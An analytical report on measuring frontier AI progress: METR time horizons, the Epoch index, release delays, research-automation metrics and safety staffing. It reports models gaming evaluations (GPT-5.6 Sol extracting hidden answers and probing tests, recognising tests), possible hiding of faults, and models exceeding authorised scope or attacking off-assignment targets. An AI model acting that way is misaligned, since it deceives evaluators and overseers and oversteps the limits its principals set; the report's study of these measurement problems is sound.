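5. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve passes 50 or 80 per cent.

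The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The model then has a 67 per cent chance on a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour task, and its 80 per cent horizon is 30 minutes. If b were 2, the 80 per cent horizon would be an hour. Two models with the same 50 per cent horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability, which matters to anyone who wants to leave one unsupervised.

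A model may succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% time horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What a time horizon can tell apart

The method separates models well when their horizons are short and far apart, but it has more trouble near the top of its range. In November 2025 METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, a nearly fivefold range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than twelvefold range. If horizons double every four months, the rate given in *METR's Updated Time Horizon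 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), that interval covers about 15 months of progress.

Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the times given for humans to complete them are more often guesses. METR had just raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In its February progress report, it already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated", meaning the best models passed almost everything in it (METR, 2026). The chart now carries a warning that readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

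This limits the triggers a planner can set. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and a planner could not reliably confirm or refute that forecast with that suite. The suite would be even less useful for the RAND trigger of software projects lasting several weeks.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A period of rapid doubling may partly reflect a range of task lengths over which difficulty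 rises slowly.

The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire with no knowledge of the project, and finds that models do worse on messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 46 per cent of internal research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, long after the best public horizons had passed that length. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such figures that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. He is right that a 12-hour horizon should not be read as 12 hours of a researcher's job. But the comparison is weaker evidence about how fast models are improving, because the two sets of tasks differ and staff may hand over harder work as models improve.

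METR has since tried to fill some of these gaps. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for skills that matter to AI research. According to Newsroom America, the 20 November update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are more relevant to the dispute between the slower and faster paths than another coding record would be.

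### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A single benchmark is informative for only part of its life, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI's index joins many benchmarks into one scale, much as an exam board compares candidates who sat different papers. It treats each model as having one capability value, C, and each benchmark as having a difficulty, D, and a slope, a:

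expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch collects the published scores and finds the values that best reproduce them. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch sets them by assigning fixed scores to reference models.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 135 would score 38 per cent and one at 145 would score 62. A model at 170 would score 95, and one at 180 would score 98. A ten-point gain in capability therefore adds 24 percentage points to the score near the middle of the benchmark but only three near the top, where a few faulty questions could hide it. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests.

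Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154 on its capabilities index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), cites Epoch's estimate that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the 6.9-point interval equals about half a year of progress. The index can separate models released a year apart, but often can't show which of two rivals from the same month is better.

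The index also can't show whether a gain is general. The best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, as it did before. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the three measures showing an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A benchmark that gave models no outside tools showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Someone who expects AI to stay narrow and someone who expects a takeoff could both have predicted the rise in the index.

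AI companies now calculate their own versions of the index. OpenAI calculates that it has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's rate covers a different period, so the 2.4-point difference between the two figures is not evidence of hidden progress.

### When access to the model is not enough

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways:

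| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The figures differ so much because the curve depends heavily on a small number of long tasks. If the model passes most of those, the curve doesn't fall to 50 per cent anywhere near the range METR has tested, and the horizon has to be extrapolated.

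None of the three ways to treat cheating is fully correct. Counting it as failure, METR's standard rule, measures what the model achieved within the rules, but the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

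METR regarded none of the numbers as robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement seems sensible, but it meant that an outside tester whose own measurement had failed was relying partly on the developer's figures.

The scaffold can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

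The foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others, since every model gets the same harness. The higher score is better evidence of what a developer could get out of the model with some effort, which is what matters to someone worried about internal use. Whether the model would have met a 90 per cent trigger depends on the harness, so anyone who sets a trigger should also specify the harness.

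Contamination also inflates scores. If a benchmark's questions have leaked into the training data, a model may remember answers instead of working them out. If a fifth of the questions have leaked, a model that gets all of those right but only 60 per cent of the others will score 68 per cent. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of contamination across widely used benchmarks, and that leading ones often saturate within two years. They recommend tests that change monthly or stay under strict access controls. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and when it tests open models, it requires the company running them to retain no data.

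A secret test doesn't help if the model can recognise it as a test. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, and saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test might raise its score by trying to satisfy the scorer, lower it by deliberately doing badly, or behave better than usual, so testers can't apply a standard correction. METR warns that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it may have learned to avoid detection. Unless testers can look inside the company's systems, a fall in visible misbehaviour would be about as likely if the model had learned to hide its faults as if it had improved, so it would be very weak evidence of improvement.

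### The delay between internal use and release

METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public and METR trusts the estimate. It also says its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. Most charts date each model by its release, although its developer may have been using it for months by then.

Developers seldom publish when internal use began, so the delay has to be estimated from other dates. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the model finished training in August 2022. Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some internal work with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release on 3 September. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the months in which Anthropic finished training three models that were still unreleased when METR reported on the company on 5 November.

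| Model | Earliest dated sign | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal work, by 7 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | End of training, July 2026 | None by 5 November | At least 3 months |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | End of training, August–September 2026 | None by 5 November | At least 5 weeks |
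| Anthropic's Model 4 | End of training, September–October 2026 | None by 5 November | At least 5 days |

Most of these figures are lower bounds. The sign for Astra is only the first public one, and the gap was still growing for Anthropic's models. The end of training also only approximates the start of internal use, since staff may begin with an early version. An estimate of one to several months seems reasonable for 2026, but five models from two companies are too few to establish an average.

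A long delay before release doesn't necessarily mean a large lead over public models, because the company may release other models in the meantime. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points out that on METR's graph, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each share a date with a public model that scores only 1.6 or 1.7 points lower. At Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. dprkay guesses that the models in each pair are versions of one underlying model. Model 4 may be further ahead.

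If the delay between developing a model and releasing it stays the same, a trend through release dates has the right slope but runs late. Suppose research moves at a constant pace, raising the private frontier by 14 points a year. If companies always wait three months to release, the public frontier will be 3.5 points behind but will rise at the same rate. If the wait grows from one month to four over a year, the public will see only nine months of progress that year, or 10.5 points, and may think that AI has slowed down. If it shrinks from four months to one, the public will see 15 months of progress, or 17.5 points, and may think that AI has sped up.

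Including unreleased models can raise estimates of AI progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the company's recent progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put it at 1.9 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. The difference is small relative to the interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

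The internal models matter more for the shape of the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then rose at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay agrees that a jump alone no longer fits, but finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a milder one than METR's. Such a graph also has to date every model by the same event. If it dates public models by their release and internal ones by the end of their training, the newest points will sit too far to the left and the line will look too steep.

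### Models visible only through their makers

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public. Charnock and colleagues note that the company published detailed benchmark results before any release, including a large gain in cyber skills. Most outsiders could only read these results. METR tested an early version in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026), and added it to its chart on 8 May. The result was "at least 16 hours", the point where METR's test suite stops being reliable. METR therefore confirmed independently that the model was very capable, but could not measure how far ahead it was.

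Outsiders know much less about GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the public release planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The public learned about this fault but not how capable the model was. A chart of released models omits it, going from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which was out by late November.

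In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is highly intelligent but often goes beyond what the user wanted. A similar fault was reported in its predecessor, GPT-6.1, but OpenAI's tests of that model are private, so outsiders can't tell from the resemblance whether the two faults have the same cause.

OpenAI disclosed a third system mainly through the mathematics it produced. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it hadn't released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. These proofs are unusually strong evidence because a mathematician can verify them without trusting OpenAI or using the model, though someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes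 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

Correct proofs show the minimum the system can do, whatever its maker claims, but not how often it succeeds. If the model had attempted 1,000 problems, 722 good papers would mean a success rate of 72 per cent. If it had attempted 100,000, the rate would be 0.7 per cent. Readers also can't tell from the papers alone how much computing each one took or how much people helped. Like record scores in mathematics, the proofs would be consistent with both the slower path and the faster one.

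### Testing before release and dating afterwards

Testing before release can include versions that the public never gets. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version called "railfree". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is more informative than either number alone, because any oddity in the simulation probably affected both models.

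The timing is less helpful, because the institute's results appeared on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began the release. METR also has a policy of waiting until a model is public, so a planner who reads only published results learns little about the strongest unreleased models before everyone else does. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from sharing conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as robust oversight.

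METR's work at Anthropic came closer to measuring what the strongest unreleased models could do at the time. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the company provided benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

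Charnock and colleagues propose instead that developers report scores for their internal models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about two-thirds in 90 days, so even the longest wait would leave readers much less out of date than some releases do. They suggest using two benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but acknowledge that the best models may soon saturate them. If developers also gave the date on which internal use began, outsiders could correct past trend lines, and developers would reveal almost nothing about their trade secrets.

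Outsiders can make a slower check without permission by studying open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Suppose a closed model reaches a certain score in January and an open one first matches it in June. From June, anyone can study a model of roughly that capability, run secret tests on it and remove its safeguards. If the open model's developer has published the numbers of parameters and training tokens, outsiders can also calculate how much compute was enough to train it.

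In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged behind closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, it put the lag at about three months on its capabilities index. In September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed that its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the best closed models scored between 53 and 58 that month. Converting that gap into months requires knowing when a closed model first scored 46 on the same version of the index.

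Outsiders can use known lags to estimate when a capability first appeared. If open models trail released closed models by three months, and developers use their models for three months before release, something an open model first does in June was probably possible inside a leading company around the previous December. Both delays can change, and they may differ between skills. Open models tuned to popular benchmarks will seem closer to the frontier than they are on unfamiliar work. Some open developers also train on the outputs of closed models, so the compute they used is a poor guide to how much the original developer needed. The method also can't date a capability until an open model has matched it.

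## Tracking how far AI does the companies' own research

Test scores for an unreleased model show what it can do, but not how much of its developer's work it has taken over. That share is more useful for telling whether AI progress will be fast or gradual. If AI systems find improvements that make their successors better at finding improvements, progress could accelerate. The pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress at the current rate within months. On a gradual path, AI still helps researchers, but scarce chips or the need for human judgement limit how much each improvement speeds up the next.

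From outside, AI doing a company's own research looks like any other use of a data centre. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the evidence comes almost entirely from companies' "patchy, voluntary releases" and that recent transparency laws do not focus on this use of AI.

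### Fourteen possible measures

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking AI research automation, its effect on the pace of progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. They rate each metric for feasibility (how easily a company could collect it) and sensitivity (how much the company might lose by sharing it). They recommend that third parties start with headcount and the distribution of compute. The last column below uses a slightly looser standard.

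| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Can an outsider estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks | High | Low | Yes, for released models |
| Experiments | People, AI and mixed teams compared on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate | Yes, at high cost |
| Experiments | Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | No |
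| Experiments | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate | Yes, for released models |
| Experiments | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Roughly |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low | No |
| Surveys | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | No |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | No |
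| Operations | Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | No |
| Operations | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Only if an incident becomes public |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Headcount, roughly |
| Organisation | Distribution of compute use | Moderate to high | High | Partly |
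| Organisation | Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate | Partly, from accounts |
| Organisation | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | No |

If companies publish what is easy to collect and harmless to reveal, the public would see many test scores and staff surveys but almost nothing about which decisions AI influences or how companies use their compute. System cards mostly fit this prediction.

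Anthropic broke the pattern in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on compute and on the monitoring of its agents. But the compute figures give only the share that went to safety in a single week and don't separate internal use from customers' use, a split that would reveal automation. The monitoring figures are also hard to interpret. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any time in August, and that a monitor blocked one in 47,000 of their more than one billion decisions. That is over 21,000 blocked decisions in a month, but an outsider can't tell how many were attempts at sabotage and how many were mistakes or false alarms.

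Most of the 14 are also lagging indicators, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because they measure automation that has already happened. Research-task scores are the main exception.

### What the more accessible measures can show

Several benchmarks test skills that AI research needs. In MLE-bench, models enter machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and in PaperBench they replicate conference papers from scratch. Most such tests cover software engineering, and few cover choosing which idea to pursue. Like other benchmarks, they quickly become too easy to measure further progress. Anthropic reports that success on one benchmark, in which a model reproduces a published paper's results using its code and data, rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Chan and colleagues conclude that rising scores can show that automation is getting closer,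 but not how far away it is. The scores can also be as uncertain as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a twelvefold interval.

Headcount is another possible indicator, because a company might employ fewer researchers if a few of them with AI can do the work of many. Outsiders can estimate the number from job adverts and LinkedIn profiles, though they have to guess who does research and who builds products. If they misclassify 10 per cent of the staff in one year and not in the next, they could miss a real fall of that size. More seriously, it is unclear whether headcount would fall or rise. Until automation is complete, AI may make each researcher more valuable, so a company that is automating its research quickly might hire more people before it reaches the point of needing hardly any. Chan and colleagues suggest also watching how much performance varies between researchers,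 because AI might help some far more than others, but the salaries and individual compute budgets that could show this are private.

A more informative indicator is the ratio of internal inference, the compute a company uses to run models for its own staff, to the compute it uses to serve customers. If the company is only growing, both should rise together. If internal inference goes from a fifth of customer use to three-fifths, AI is probably doing more of the company's work. A breakthrough in efficiency could hide this change, since the same agents would need fewer chips.

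Outsiders can't yet calculate that ratio. Epoch estimated that about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to experiments and other research. That category includes internal inference, which could have been almost none of it or most of it.

Compute's share of research spending should rise as machines replace labour, but it can also rise for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on staff and other research costs, making compute 75 per cent of the total. If chip prices rise by half, the same compute costs $9 billion and the share becomes 82 per cent. If prices stay the same but the company adds a $2 billion training run, the share becomes 80 per cent. Because neither change involves any automation, a planner who knew the share fairly exactly from audited accounts could still learn little from it about how much research AI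 does.

Researchers can also use models whose training compute they know to estimate how much less compute a given score requires each year. The result depends heavily on scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Measuring only at the smaller scale would have understated the gain at the larger one by a factor of about four, and both scales are tiny by current standards.

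Chip rental prices are a rougher guide, but tracking them requires no access to the companies. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that they should rise if algorithms improve faster than the supply of chips grows, because each chip then does more valuable work. Ordinary growth in customer demand would also raise them.

### The companies' own figures

The figures that companies publicise most are not among the 14 metrics. They measure code or tasks, and each company chose its own definition.

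| Series | Values | What counts | Who measured it | What could raise it without faster research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, new code written by AI | 25%, then 50%, then 75% | Code that AI generates and engineers accept | Google | Longer code, more routine changes, wider use outside AI research |
| Anthropic, merged code | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Code by Claude that enters the company's shared codebase | Anthropic | Longer code, more minor fixes |
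| Anthropic, research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | Lighter supervision, more generous raters |
| OpenAI, "automated research intern" | Reached in September 2026 | A system does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | OpenAI | Easier tasks, more human help |

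Google's figures for the share of its new code generated by AI are the weakest evidence about AI research, because most of the company's programmers work on other things. The share was a quarter in October 2024, when the series began, and had reached half by the time Chan and colleagues wrote in early 2026. This shows that engineers have adopted the tools widely, which one would expect on either path.

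Anthropic's figure for merged code comes closer to measuring how much of the company's research AI does, but it has the same weakness as any count of code. Models tend to write at length, and the fifth that people still write may be the hardest part. A casual reader may also be unsure of the figure itself, because The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and a headline in The Decoder that gave over 90 per cent refer to the same essay.

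The share of work that Claude leads is more relevant because it covers research as well as programming. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads". Anthropic built the index, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as a prototype, from Slack messages and other internal records. By August more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

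At least 64 per cent of the work was therefore at AL3, one level below "leads". Some of it could move up if staff checked on Claude less often, even if Claude had not improved. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. The index would also rise if a new model gave the same records higher ratings.

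The share of tasks above a fixed cut-off can rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months even when the underlying change is steady. Suppose the degree of automation across all the company's tasks forms a bell curve that moves up at a constant speed. If the share above the cut-off goes from 1 to 26 per cent in the first six months, it will reach about 85 per cent in the next six. After that it can rise by only about 15 percentage points more, however quickly the AI improves.

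OpenAI's intern is a single milestone, so it doesn't show a trend. In its *Research acceleration* post, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. The time saved depends on how large those interventions were. A researcher who answers one question has saved most of a day, but one who has to find and fix a subtle error may have saved no time. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it.

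### How AI can write most of the code and barely speed up research

A hypothetical research project takes 100 hours: 20 to choose and design the experiments, 30 to write the code, 30 to run the experiments, and 20 to check and interpret the results. If AI writes 80 per cent of the code ten times as fast as a person, people spend 6 hours on the coding and the AI spends 2.4.

| Case | Coding | Everything else | Total hours | Speed-up |
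|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 70 | 100 | 1.00 |
| AI writes 80% of the code | 8.4 | 70 | 78.4 | 1.28 |
| Checking the AI's code also takes 10 more hours | 8.4 | 80 | 88.4 | 1.13 |
| The AI's 80% was also the easy part, and had taken only half the coding time | 16.5 | 80 | 96.5 | 1.04 |

Even if the code appeared instantly and needed no extra checking, the project would still take 70 hours, a speed-up of 1.43. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

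speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the step that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that step has become. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had this problem when Claude wrote so much code that human review became the constraint.

The example treats the project as one line of work. A researcher can start a second project while the first experiment runs, so AI might increase the number of projects more than it shortens each one. That helps only if there are enough chips to run the extra experiments.

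By the same formula, a slow start is a poor guide to what comes later. If AI did half of all the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the pace would double. At 90 per cent it would be ten times as fast, and at 95 per cent 20 times. The rise from 90 to 95 per cent would double the pace but look minor on a chart of the share automated. Chan and colleagues make a similar argument about a single remaining human task, such as setting the direction of research. Their metrics could show extensive automation without much acceleration, then barely move when AI took over that task and progress sped up sharply.

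Sarma and colleagues suggest automation of more than half of AI research as a trigger. If the other half stays as slow as before, crossing that threshold can at most roughly double the pace of research. It is a reasonable point for a review, but a planner who expected dramatic acceleration by then might wrongly conclude that automation doesn't matter.

### Whether research has sped up

Data from ordinary software development fit the bottleneck account. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. The formula above gives about this result if writing code was 36 per cent of the work on a release before AI. App developers and frontier model developers have different bottlenecks, so the 30 per cent figure can't be applied directly to frontier models.

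The evidence for scepticism about AI speeding up research at AI companies looked stronger in the spring of 2026 than it does now. In May, Todd judged that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Naam later interpreted an OpenAI chart as showing that the company's agents had flat results on real research tasks, though staff may have given the agents harder tasks as they improved.

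Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which is the threshold in its safety framework: two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate within one year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from about the same time, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Around six weeks later, METR published the results of its investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR had also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration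 that was occurring".

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because METR's range includes speeds well below a doubling, the framework's threshold uses an older baseline, and a pace can double before anyone will call the change sustained. Still, METR's estimate is the better guide to October, because it used newer models and did not come from the company. Cotra read her METR colleagues' report as suggesting that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

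METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80 per cent of the extra pace, then on the benchmark estimate of 1.9 times, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Staff still used the models mainly as assistants. METR also warned that its measure could exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

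Employees gave much higher numbers in informal Slack polls. Those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity is not the company's. But their estimate and the lower one could both be right. If the work that staff do 12 times faster used to take up 55 per cent of the research cycle, and nothing else changed, the whole cycle would run about twice as fast.

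In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. A more careful survey would not necessarily settle much, because even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said that the model could not do the job, about one in six of the whole staff might have disagreed.

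METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Even specialists had therefore underestimated the acceleration from public information.

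## Signs of how much developers invest in safety

If AI is speeding up research at the leading companies, planners also want to know whether safety work is keeping up. Outsiders judge this from four kinds of evidence. Inputs are the staff, money and compute a company gives to safety. Activities are what it does with them, such as testing models, publishing papers and writing system cards. Commitments are promises about future conduct, mostly made in safety frameworks. Results are the failures a company prevents, or finds and fixes.

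Inputs are the most private of the four. Companies write papers and frameworks for outsiders to read, but they can move people or chips between projects without telling anyone, and publishing staffing and compute figures would help rivals guess their plans. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many developers invest substantially in safety but finds that outsiders can see little of the detail. It proposes letting auditors see how a company allocates its compute.

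Results are the hardest to measure, because a disaster that never happened leaves no record and finding a failure can be a good or bad sign. Suppose two companies each check 1,000 training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and each finds 100 faulty ones. Their published counts would be identical even if the first company had missed 20 faulty environments and the second had missed 300.

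Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month from April, and flagged over 10 per cent of those in use for faults such as tasks a model could cheat on. Nobody knows how many faults the company missed, though it admits that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings and left flawed environments in training. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests, so testing the finished model doesn't settle the question either.

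### What counts as safety work

The number of safety staff at a company depends on how "safety" is defined. In a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, the Future of Life Institute asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". Its team builds safety filters and blocks jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). The index found no papers by Z.ai on extreme risks. Z.ai therefore has at least ten safety staff if protecting current products counts as safety work, but possibly none if only research on future dangers does.

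Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to "security, reliability, and privacy" in the spring of 2026. If they were split evenly among the three, about 50 went to security. A count of safety staff limited to research on misaligned models would include none of them. Anthropic's recruiters use the word "safety" broadly. The post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* advertises machine-learning jobs in safeguards and mentions "nontechnical roles in Safety".

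Much safety work also serves a commercial purpose. For example, fixing a training task that rewards cheating makes a model safer and probably more useful to customers. A company could therefore double its reported safety staff just by relabelling existing employees. Planners should trust a change within one series, counted the same way each time, more than a comparison between companies that each define safety work their own way.

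### Staff

Outsiders can use public profiles to estimate how many people a company employs on safety, but many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have the same job title, "member of technical staff". The estimate therefore depends on how people choose to describe their work. Suppose a company has 133 safety staff, of whom 60 per cent say so online, and another 20 people describe their work as safety when it is mostly something else. An outsider would count about 100. If 80 per cent of the safety staff say so a year later, the count rises to about 126 even though the company has hired nobody.

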